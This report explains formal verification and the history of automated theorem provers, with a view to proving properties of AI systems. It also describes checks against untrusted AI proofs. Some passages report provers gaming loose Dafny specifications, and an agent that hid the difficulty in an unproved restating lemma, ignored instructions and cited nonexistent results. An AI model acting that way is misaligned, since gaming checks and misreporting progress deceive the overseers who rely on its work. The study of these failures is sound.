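# When automated proof will be strong enough to verify properties of AI systems

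## What it means to prove something about an AI system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, with a computer checking each step of the proof. For most of its history, only specialists did this, and only for small, critical things such as processors, compilers and cryptographic code. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, can now write such proofs. Some researchers hope to use this ability to prove that an AI system has the properties its makers claim. How soon this could work depends on which part of the system and which property they want to verify.

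Proof is attractive because it covers every input in its scope, including the ones nobody thought of, while a test runs a program on only one. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes testing as making "exists" claims and verification as making "forall" claims. A "forall" claim is stronger but also more fragile, because a single mistake in anything the proof depends on can invalidate it.

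### A sorting function

Before anyone can prove that a program for sorting a list of numbers is correct, someone has to define what "correct" means. This definition is called a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what a program or system must do.

A first attempt might require only that the output be in order, each number no larger than the next. This is not enough. A function that threw its input away and always returned the empty list would pass, since an empty list has nothing out of order. So the specification needs a second condition, that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times (a permutation, in mathematical terms). The second condition alone would not do either, because a function that returned its input untouched would meet it. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook for the proof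 assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), joins the two. A function f is a sorting algorithm if, for every list xs,

sorted(f(xs)) and permutation(xs, f(xs)).

The program in that chapter sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the number where it belongs. The proof has the same structure. The empty list is already in order. If the program sorts the shorter list correctly, the full list also comes out in order, provided that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. That condition is a lemma, an intermediate statement that needs its own proof. A similar lemma shows that inserting loses and duplicates nothing. Together, these steps prove the theorem for lists of any length.

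Two features of this toy example also appear in large projects. First, the wording of a specification affects how hard it is to prove that a program meets it. The textbook gives another definition of "in order" that compares every pair of positions in the list, not just neighbours, and although the two definitions are equivalent, the proof from the second is much harder. Second, the specification doesn't cover running time or memory, so a sorting program that took a thousand years to finish would still satisfy it.

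### Checking is cheap, finding is not

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program in which people write proofs and which checks them mechanically. Much of the program is there for convenience, including libraries, editing tools and "tactics", which are small programs that search for the next few steps of a proof. These parts don't have to be correct. In Lean, a small part of the system called the kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic, and *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which says that a small checker should guarantee the correctness of everything else. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts the kernel of one system, HOL Light, at several hundred lines of code. The same survey found that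 most of 27 other provers had no such kernel, so "machine-checked" proofs vary widely in how much assurance they provide.

The kernel's work is routine. It checks that each step follows from the rule and earlier results the step relies on. Whoever writes the proof has to search for those steps. Many valid steps are available at each point, most of them don't lead to a proof, and progress often depends on inventing a lemma that isn't in the original problem. The sorting proof needed a couple of these lemmas, but a proof about a real system needs thousands.

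The best-known example of that labour is the verification of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C code had taken 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof and 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of C. Kleppmann's self-described wild guess is that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of this kind.

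The same gap exists in pure mathematics, where AI has made writing machine-checkable proofs much faster. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians expected its translation into Lean to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of agents running its model Claude did it in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces). The result is 13 million lines long, but nobody has to read them to know that the theorem follows, because Lean checked the proof. Checking can also be quick. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, anyone can download the machine-checkable proofs with which an OpenAI model settled ten open problems and verify them in minutes.

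This asymmetry allows an untrusted AI to search for proofs. If a language model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, wasting some computing time. Kleppmann therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, whose errors are harmful almost everywhere else.

A model trying to get a proof accepted may find a way to do so without proving anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The weakest is a mark in the editor, which shows that the kernel accepted the theorem given everything the file imports. But an imported file may contain an unfinished proof, which Lean treats as an assumption, so the next check is a command that lists every assumption the theorem depends on. A third check replays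 the stored proofs through the kernel. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", the manual recommends a program called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statements to be proved. Comparator then builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, confirms that its statements exactly match those in the file, and, at its strictest setting, checks the proof with several independently written kernels, because any one kernel can have bugs.

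### What remains on trust

Comparator cannot check whether the statement in the trusted file is the right one. Lean can establish that a theorem has a proof, but people have to judge whether the theorem means what they think it means. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean: the kernel, the definitions, the specification, and the mathematical models of the hardware and the environment. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security.

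The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment that shows the limits of what a proof covers. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. Another agent then attacked the code. In more than 105 million trial runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside it. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had not been verified. The other was in Lean's runtime, the hand-written C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses, and a malformed 156-byte file could trigger it. The theorem about compression is still true, but as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, a proof about a program extends to the compiled program only if you also trust the compiler.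 The same applies to the runtime.

People have to review the trusted base by hand, so its size matters. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. The trusted part is about 250 times shorter than the proof, but it is still a lot to read closely. Keles would like people to stop talking about "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved and the things taken on trust. This is good advice for AI systems, which people are quick to call "provably safe".

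### Four targets

An AI system is a trained model together with the programs that train, run and confine it. Proofs about these parts differ greatly in kind, so it helps to separate four targets, in rough order of difficulty.

1. Ordinary software around a model. Companies run models inside conventional programs, among them the sandbox, which confines any code that the model writes or runs. A property worth proving is that the sandbox has no memory errors: whatever input it receives, it never reads or writes memory outside its allotted area. Because this property is nearly the same for every program, engineers can define it once and reuse it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They have limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's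 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists: particular entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a modelled processor and operating system. A proof about a sandbox reveals nothing about the model inside. It holds however the model behaves, since to the sandbox the model's output is one more input.

2. Training and inference code. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ, often billions of numbers, to reduce a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the model does on its training data. The program computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a little way downhill. The property to prove is that the program computes the gradient of the loss its authors stated. Computers round their numbers, so a realistic version requires the program's answer g(θ) to stay within a set error δ for every permitted θ: ‖g(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖ ≤ δ.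 Mistakes here can be hard to notice, because a program with a slightly wrong gradient may run without complaint and produce a worse model. Whether the stated loss was a sensible thing to minimise is outside the proof.

3. Numerically stated properties of a trained network. Suppose a classifier f assigns the label "stop sign" to an image x₀. One can ask for a proof that no small alteration changes the label: for every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x₀). Neural network verification is the field that proves such statements. The specification fits on one line, but the object under study is a mass of numbers that came out of training, with none of the structure that a programmer gives to code. The result is also narrow. It does not establish that "stop sign" was the right label, and it covers one image and its close neighbours.

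4. Behavioural properties of a large general model. Here the wish is, for instance, that a model never helps anyone make a nerve agent. The statement ranges over every possible conversation, and "helps" has no agreed mathematical definition. The same sentence about chemistry may be harmless to a student and useful to a poisoner. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a programme for guarantees of this sort, asks for three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings respond to it, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in that world model or bounds the probability of a violation. The world model then belongs to the trusted base, beside the kernel and the specification. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write down behavioural properties of this breadth at all.

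### When a proof counts as practical

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that formal verification was "likely to go mainstream in the foreseeable future". Eleven months later Keles judged that AI had already made it mainstream. Both may well be right, but nobody can check the prediction because it doesn't specify how widely used formal verification must become, or by when.

To be testable, a forecast of when proof will become practical needs specific thresholds, though the exact choices are debatable. A reasonable standard is that proof is practical for a given target when a developer's ordinary engineers, without a specialist in proof assistants, can obtain it for less than the system cost to build. The proof should cover the deployed version rather than a smaller one, and it should be ready before the next release replaces that version. Its trusted base, the part assumed correct without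 proof, should be small enough for an outside reviewer to read in full.

By this standard, seL4 was a triumph in 2009 but was not practical. Recent projects come closer in some respects than in others. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for smart contracts. The borrow checker enforces rules on how programs share access to data. The verification took 27 working days with Claude's help, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That is fast enough for many release schedules. But Sergey is a specialist, the novel proof strategies still needed human insight, and the time saved is uncertain because nobody did the work without AI for comparison.

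The release cycle affects proofs about the four targets differently. A sandbox may stay much the same through several generations of models, and its proof then remains valid. But retraining a network changes its parameters, so a proof about the old network does not carry over. If a developer ships a new model every three months and a proof about a model's behaviour takes a year, the model will have been replaced before the proof is finished.

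### Why one date does not give the next

Better provers speed up only the search for proofs, which may not be the bottleneck for harder targets, so recent progress may not carry over from verified libraries to verified training code and then to verified models. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, which gives them a reason to stress the work that still needs experts, but Kleppmann, who doesn't have that interest, expected the same shift.

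Fermat's Last Theorem was an easy case in this respect because its statement dated from about 1637, everyone agreed what it meant, and it was known to be true. Memory safety is almost as easy. It has a standard definition, and when a proof attempt exposes a bug, an engineer can fix it and try again. Verifying training code takes more groundwork because someone must first write trustworthy models of rounding and of the specialised chips the code runs on.

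A trained network may also lack the property the developer wants to prove. If a tiny alteration to an image of a stop sign makes the network classify it as something else, no prover can show otherwise, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer has to train a different network that has the property, preferably for reasons a prover can find. This is a machine learning problem, and how soon it is solved depends little on progress in Lean.

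For general models, the difficulty arises even before the proof, in stating the property formally. Keles compares software to a car. The engine, like a database, has a clean mathematical description, while the seat, like a user interface, depends on taste and demand and has no formula. Helpfulness and harm are more like the seat. AI may help here too, and Kleppmann imagines agents that translate between plain language and formal specifications, at some risk of losing subtleties. A person can check the translation for a sorting function by reading it, but "never helps with a described harm" has no accepted formal version yet to compare a translation with.

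## The historical record: provers built by hand, 1956 to 2019

Until about 2019, nearly all provers searched by rules that programmers wrote by hand. Proof assistants developed alongside automated theorem provers, which take a statement and search for a proof without human guidance. The history of both shows how quickly machine-checked proofs became deeper and easier to produce before machine learning, and that pace is a natural starting point for a forecast.

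### The first provers

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It worked on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", as Whitehead and Russell had set it out in *Principia Mathematica*. It had five axioms and a rule called modus ponens, which allows q to be concluded from p and "if p then q". The program often worked backwards. Given a goal q, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if p then q" and made p its new goal. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter and ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14.

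The Logic Theorist's inventors wanted to model how people solve problems. The logician Hao Wang, who only wanted proofs, soon did much better with a systematic method that always ended in a proof or a disproof. On an IBM 704, his program proved over 200 theorems from *Principia* in about 37 minutes, all but three minutes of which were spent reading the input and printing the results. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, thinks Wang partly missed the point of the Logic Theorist. But its designers had invited the comparison by implying that the only alternative to their approach was to generate every possible proof in turn.

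Wang then moved on to first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Church and Turing had shown in the 1930s that no program can decide every statement in this logic, yet Wang's program proved all of the roughly 400 first-order theorems in *Principia*. It could do so, Wang explained, because every one of them could be rewritten in the same, especially simple form, so even a perfect score on a famous set of theorems can overstate what a prover can do.

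### Resolution and saturation

A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid first-order statement, but it may never end if the statement is invalid. The earliest provers substituted objects into the axioms blindly and proved only the simplest theorems. In 1965 J. A. Robinson published a far better method, resolution, which needs only one rule of inference.

Resolution works on clauses, which are simple claims joined by "or" (written ∨, with ¬ for "not"). Take two clauses about programs running on a computer:

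1. ¬Writes(x) ∨ Permitted(x)
2. Writes(a) ∨ Idle(a)

The first means that any program x that writes to the disk has permission to do so. The second means that one particular program, a, is either writing or idle. The rule looks for a claim in one clause that contradicts a claim in the other. Writes(a) and ¬Writes(x) contradict each other once x stands for a, so the prover makes that substitution, a step called unification. It then drops the contradictory pair and joins what is left:

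Permitted(a) ∨ Idle(a)

This follows because if a is writing, clause 1 implies that it has permission, and if it isn't, clause 2 implies that it is idle. To prove a theorem, the prover adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and resolves clauses until it derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. Here the negation consists of ¬Permitted(a) and ¬Idle(a), and two more resolutions produce the empty clause.

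In resolution, every new clause can combine with many earlier ones. As Davis recounts, plain resolution could easily produce thousands of clauses without reaching a proof, so researchers worked on choosing which clauses to combine first. Otter, written at Argonne National Laboratory, and the later provers Vampire and E use a procedure called saturation. The prover picks a clause from a waiting list, usually a short one but occasionally an old one, so that no clause stays on the list forever. It combines this clause with all those it has already processed, simplifies the results, discards the redundant ones and adds the rest to the waiting list.

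The best-known success of this approach was the proof of the Robbins conjecture. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and in the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations were enough to define it. Neither Robbins nor Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, could settle the question. EQP, a prover related to Otter, found a proof on 10 October 1996. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that the search took eight days on one processor. It was the last of fourteen long searches with different settings, which took about five weeks of computing in all, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*.

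EQP found the proof without guidance during the run, but it relied on earlier human work. In the early 1980s Steve Winker had proved that deriving a much weaker condition would be enough, and EQP derived that condition. The problem also suited a machine unusually well, since it consisted of three equations and needed no library of earlier mathematics. EQP took eight days to find the proof, which had about 15 steps.

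### SAT and SMT solvers

Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam spent the summer of 1958 working on the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether a propositional formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. They thought this was the main obstacle to first-order provers. Davis later admitted they were wrong, but their method became the basis of one of the most useful tools in verification.

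Suppose a formula requires all of (p ∨ q), (¬p ∨ q) and (¬q ∨ r). The solver first tries setting p to true. The second clause then forces q to be true, and the third forces r to be true, which solves the problem. If setting p to true had led to a contradiction, the solver would have gone back and tried p false. In the worst case, the work doubles with each added variable. Since the 1990s, solvers have learned a new clause from each dead end, which keeps them from repeating the same mistake. They can often handle formulas with millions of variables.

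An SMT solver adds arithmetic and other theories, which makes it suitable for checking programs. Say a program is about to read entry i + 1 of an array whose n entries are numbered from 0, and has checked only that 0 ≤ i < n. A verification tool asks the solver for whole numbers that satisfy

0 ≤ i, i < n and i + 1 ≥ n.

The solver finds i = 0 and n = 1, so the program has a bug. If the programmer tightens the check to i < n − 1, the solver shows that no such numbers exist, so this read is safe for every input. Solvers answer many questions of this kind in a fraction of a second. They are much weaker on loops, where someone usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass.

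### Proof assistants and Sledgehammer

For deeper theorems, people wrote the proofs themselves. LCF, which Robin Milner's group developed in the 1970s, introduced a way to make long proofs trustworthy. It treats "theorem" as a special type of data that only the kernel can create, so other code must call the kernel to apply a rule. Harrison's *Formal Proof* compares this to an operating system, in which only the kernel may run in privileged mode. Isabelle and HOL Light follow this design. Coq (now Rocq) instead makes proofs trustworthy by building a complete proof object that its kernel rechecks.

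Much of the work in these systems is clerical. A user usually has to cite each earlier theorem by name, from libraries that contain thousands. Thomas Hales, who led the largest formal proof of the period, recorded about ten thousand searches for lemmas.

Sledgehammer, which Lawrence Paulson's group added to Isabelle in the 2000s, reduces this labour by calling automatic provers. When a user is stuck on a step, Sledgehammer selects hundreds of library facts that look relevant, translates them into a simpler logic and sends them to provers such as E and Vampire and to SMT solvers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to rebuild the argument inside Isabelle, where the kernel checks it. Sledgehammer can often prove a step that an expert would consider routine, but the expert still has to break the theorem down into such steps.

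### The large projects

Four projects show what experts could do with these tools. The sizes below include definitions and, for CompCert, the compiler itself. Line counts from different proof assistants are only roughly comparable.

| Project | Finished | Lines of formal text | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem (Coq) | 2005 | 60,000 | not published | – |
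| CompCert, early version (Coq) | 2009 | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
| seL4 (Isabelle) | 2009 | 200,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Flyspeck (HOL Light, Isabelle) | 2014 | 500,000 | 20 | 25,000 |

The four colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer check that nobody could follow by hand. Gonthier's formal proof, which he describes in *Formal Proof*, relies on a list of 633 map fragments, some of which require about 20 million cases each. Gonthier wrote a checking program inside Coq, proved once that its positive answers are always right, and had Coq run it. This part took a few months of part-time work, but formalizing the theory of maps took a few years because earlier authors had relied on pictures and common knowledge that Coq could not use.

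Hales met similar difficulties with the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, but the twelve referees gave up from exhaustion. Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to formalise the whole argument. Checking its roughly one thousand inequalities took about 5,000 processor hours. In a retrospective, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales complains most about having to verify an old program for generating graphs, which violated a "cardinal rule" against verifying code that wasn't written with verification in mind. Most code for training AI systems wasn't either. Hales calls a gap in the project's chain of proof its weakest link. The team proved one large result in Isabelle, translated the statement into HOL Light by hand, and assumed it there without proof.

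CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C. Xavier Leroy proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. About 14% of the early version's 42,000 lines were the compiler's algorithms and 76% were the proof, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Leroy also avoided some of the hardest proofs. For example, the method that assigns variables to the processor's registers is difficult to prove correct, so CompCert runs it unverified, passes each result to a small verified checker, and stops compiling if the check fails. By 2018 CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines and taken six person-years of work, according to Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

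### What seL4 cost

The verification of the seL4 microkernel provides the clearest figures on effort. Its main theorem is that the C code can do only what an abstract specification of the kernel permits. The team wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The work took 20 person-years, or about 2.3 per thousand lines of C.

These are slight underestimates because, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof left out 1,200 lines of start-up code. But about nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team estimated that verifying a second kernel of the same kind would take six person-years, or about 0.7 person-years per thousand lines. Designing and programming seL4 had taken 2.2 person-years. Even on the team's hopeful estimate, proof would take nearly three times as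 much work as the software, and so fail the test that it should take less work than building the system.

Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification then exposed another 144. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the kernel's binary code (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*), so the proof no longer relied on the C compiler being correct.

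The work needed to change the kernel varied widely. Adding a simple, self-contained system call took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. Another new feature changed under 5% of the code but broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on, and the team needed about a person-year to repair the proofs. A developer that often changes its software would have to do such work repeatedly.

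### Predictions and the trend

In a 1957 speech, published the following year, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their full list of predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The Robbins proof of 1996 arguably fulfilled the theorem prediction, though people had posed the question and supplied a key lemma. The ten open problems that an OpenAI model recently settled fit the prediction better, but they were settled almost six decades after the deadline.

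Pessimists were also wrong. The French mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki called the complete formalisation of mathematics "absolutely unrealizable", in a passage that Harrison quotes. They were thinking of people writing out every step by hand. Gonthier and Hales later used computers to check the steps, and formalised proofs far longer than Bourbaki had considered feasible.

The biggest change over these decades was that experts could finish larger proofs. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA trying to verify an operating system completed a fifth of its proofs in five person-years. Thirty years later, the seL4 team completed all of its proofs. But automatic search still handled mainly short proofs and routine casework. The table shows no sign that proof-writing was becoming many times faster, although three projects are too few to establish a trend. Kleppmann observes that, for most software,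 the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs needed to remove them.

Extrapolating this trend from 2019 would have badly underestimated how much AI would reduce the effort of writing proofs. The record is a better guide to the effort of writing specifications, which remains even when proofs are easy to write. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, less than 2% of the effort spent on the proof. But the team made some 300 changes to it during the first stage of the proof, many of them to correct design faults found while attempting the proof.

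## The historical record: learned provers and autoformalization

Hand-built provers could search quickly through steps of a known kind, but they were poor at producing anything new. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, give a small example. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5 from the definitions of 4 and 5, a prover can show that both sides equal 4 + 1, but it first has to come up with that expression. Endless other expressions fit the pattern, and almost none of them help. Polu and Sutskever, then at OpenAI, suspected that a language model could write the useful ones. Their model wrote the proof steps itself, whereas earlier neural networks had mostly ranked lemmas or clauses inside existing provers.

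### Learning from accepted proofs

In a learned prover, a trained neural network guides the search or writes the proofs. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the process with a small goal in Lean: for natural numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k.

The model receives the goal as text and proposes a few tactics. Suppose one of them cites the hypothesis n ≤ m. Lean rejects it, because n ≤ m is not the goal. Another is induction on k, which means proving the statement for k = 0 and showing that if it holds for k, it holds for k + 1. Lean accepts this and replaces the goal with two smaller ones, and the model proposes tactics for those. The whole proof takes four accepted steps.

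| Goal | Step that Lean accepts |
|---|---|
| n + k ≤ m + k, given n ≤ m | Induction on k |
| n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | Cite the hypothesis n ≤ m |
| n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), given n + k ≤ m + k | Cancel the 1 on each side, using a library theorem |
| n + k ≤ m + k | Cite the induction hypothesis |

With harder goals, the proposals soon branch into a large tree of open goals, most of them useless, and a search program selects which to work on next. Some provers instead have the model write a whole proof at once, which Lean then accepts or rejects.

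Each row of the table is also a training example, since it pairs a goal with a step that worked. Such examples used to be scarce. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) put the largest collection of human-written formal proofs at under 0.6 gigabytes, which is very little for training a neural network.

Expert iteration gets around the shortage by training a model on its own successes. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues applied it to about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A model trained on the library's human proofs attempted every theorem, and Lean filtered out the failures. The team then retrained the model on the remaining proofs and repeated the process. Between the first round and the ninth, the share of theorems proved rose from 68% to 76% and the average proof got shorter.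 By then the model had written over 90% of its own training data. It also trained on goals that the search had reached but never proved, which helped it learn to estimate how far a goal was from a proof.

Retraining also solved problems that extra attempts did not. The team generated 5,600 inequalities of graded difficulty and supplied proofs for only a hundred other, easy ones. The retrained model progressed through the easier levels and solved six inequalities at the hardest level, while a model that kept searching without retraining solved none there. In chess or Go, a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. A prover has no opponent, so someone has to supply problems that are only slightly too hard for it.

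Many later provers use reinforcement learning, which learns from rejected proofs as well as accepted ones. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes that attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward of the group (many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards). If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. So reinforcement learning also needs problems of the right difficulty.

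It also needs sound specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used this method to train models to write verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The models' score from the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But many specifications were loose, and the models had learned to satisfy them without doing the intended job, like the sorting function that always returns an empty list. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their programs in response to the verifier's messages, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

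### From GPT-f to AlphaProof

Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution. For each open goal, the model wrote 32 candidate steps, and the verifier discarded the invalid ones. The search then moved to whichever goal lay on the path that the model rated most probable. GPT-f proved 56% of a set of theorems kept out of its training, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. Some of its short new proofs entered Metamath's library, which as far as Polu and Sutskever knew was a first for deep learning. They also found that GPT-f did better if it had first trained on ordinary text, and better still if that text was mathematical, an early sign that general training carries over to formal proof.

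HyperTree Proof Search, from Meta, improved the choice of which goal to work on next. It added a critic, a model that estimates how likely the prover is to be able to prove a given goal. When a tactic splits a goal g into subgoals g₁, g₂ and so on, the split is useful only if the prover can prove all of them. The value of g is therefore a product:

v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × …

If the prover has already solved one subgoal (value 1) and the critic rates the other at 0.1, the goal's value is 0.1, and the search will probably try another tactic. Lample and colleagues also replaced the rounds of expert iteration with continuous training, in which the searching programs regularly fetched the newest version of the model. They tested this on 160 identities of the kind found in mathematics books. A model trained only on computer-generated examples never proved more than 36% of the identities, even with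 a similar number of attempts, while the continuously trained model proved 91%.

These provers still could not plan. Polu and colleagues thought their prover's main limitation was that it could seldom chain more than two or three non-trivial steps. Draft, Sketch, and Prove took the plan from an ordinary written proof. One of its examples is a proof that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The written proof completes the square. Since 28(a − 5/28)² is never negative, 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and the inequality follows because 25/28 is less than 1. A language model turns this argument into a formal sketch, a chain of intermediate claims with their justifications left blank. Sledgehammer, helped by some standard tactics, then tries to fill in the blanks.

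On a set of competition problems, the method raised the share proved from 20.9% to 39.3% when people wrote the informal proofs, and to 38.9% when a language model wrote them, even though nobody had checked the model's drafts. A draft could contain mistakes as long as it led to a useful sketch. The method also made larger models practical because it called them far less often. Earlier provers made so many calls during a search that they used models with under a billion parameters, while Jiang and colleagues could use general models with up to 175 billion. The model that wrote the sketches had no special training for the task and worked from three examples in its prompt.

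The next systems returned to specialised training on a larger scale. DeepSeek-Prover, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned by reinforcement, with Lean's proof checks as feedback. According to Tan, it explored proof steps as a tree so that it could back out of dead ends. Its second version broke a hard problem into smaller steps before proving any of them. Goedel-Prover used smaller models and started from the verified proofs in Mathlib. It relied heavily on repeated attempts, writing up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems.

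AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Adam Marblestone, a board member of Lean FRO, explains in Asterisk that DeepMind made up for a shortage of training material by using a version of its general model, Gemini, to translate mathematics from ordinary language into Lean. Lean then rejected the invalid proofs. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it generated similar but easier ones, trained on those, and worked up to the original. This gave it a supply of problems of increasing difficulty, which the OpenAI team had partly had to write by hand.

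### Agents that plan and repair

Since 2025 the leading provers have been agents, meaning language models that use tools in a loop and choose each action based on earlier results. Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to call tools during training, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Numina-Lean-Agent is instead a general coding agent with access to Lean tools and other models it can consult.

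*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, in detail. It starts from a Lean file containing the theorem, with "sorry", Lean's marker for a gap, in place of the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and Gemini revises the file again. Gemini can also split the goal into lemmas, leave a gap in each and pass the gaps to AlphaProof. The full version also keeps a shared store of partial proofs. Lean cannot measure how promising an unfinished proof is, so a cheaper model ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the agents build mostly on the highest-ranked ones.

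In one run, on a question about number bases open since 1996, the agent both planned a proof and repaired it. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large enough N. The agent guessed that they do not and wrote a proof sketch. AlphaProof proved the supporting bounds but failed on the central claim, which the agent judged "too monolithic". The agent then split the claim into two steps, finding powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide and showing that the sums leave large gaps near those powers. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof proved all the parts.

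DeepMind ran the full agent on 353 open problems from the collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and colleagues, and it solved nine. The nine are separate formal statements, but they come from seven numbered problems, and two are variants of the problem as listed. Two of the Erdős problems dated from 1970. The agent also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

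The solved Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each in computing. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this figure excludes the unsuccessful searches, and the agent failed on 344 of the 353 problems. If a failed search cost as much as a successful one, the price per solved problem would be about 39 times higher, or roughly $10,000. That may still be cheap for a result mathematicians had wanted for decades. But a verification project would have to budget for the failed searches too, because nobody knows beforehand which proofs will succeed.

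When the agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved. Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other attempts it relied on "established results" that did not exist in the literature. Neither failure could pass as a proof, because Lean flags every gap.

### Autoformalization

All these systems start from a formal statement, which someone has to write. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics, code or requirements into a formal language. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed applying it to the whole mathematical literature. One model would translate a text into formal language, where a verifier could check it. A second model would translate the result back into English, and the system would keep the formal version only if the English matched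 the original. The accepted translations could then train a prover.

Language models made autoformalization practical. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that large models could translate mathematical statements into formal language after seeing only a few examples. When Wu's team used these translations as practice problems for expert iteration, Thor, an existing Isabelle prover, went from solving 29.9% to 35.2% of the competition problems that Jiang and colleagues used.

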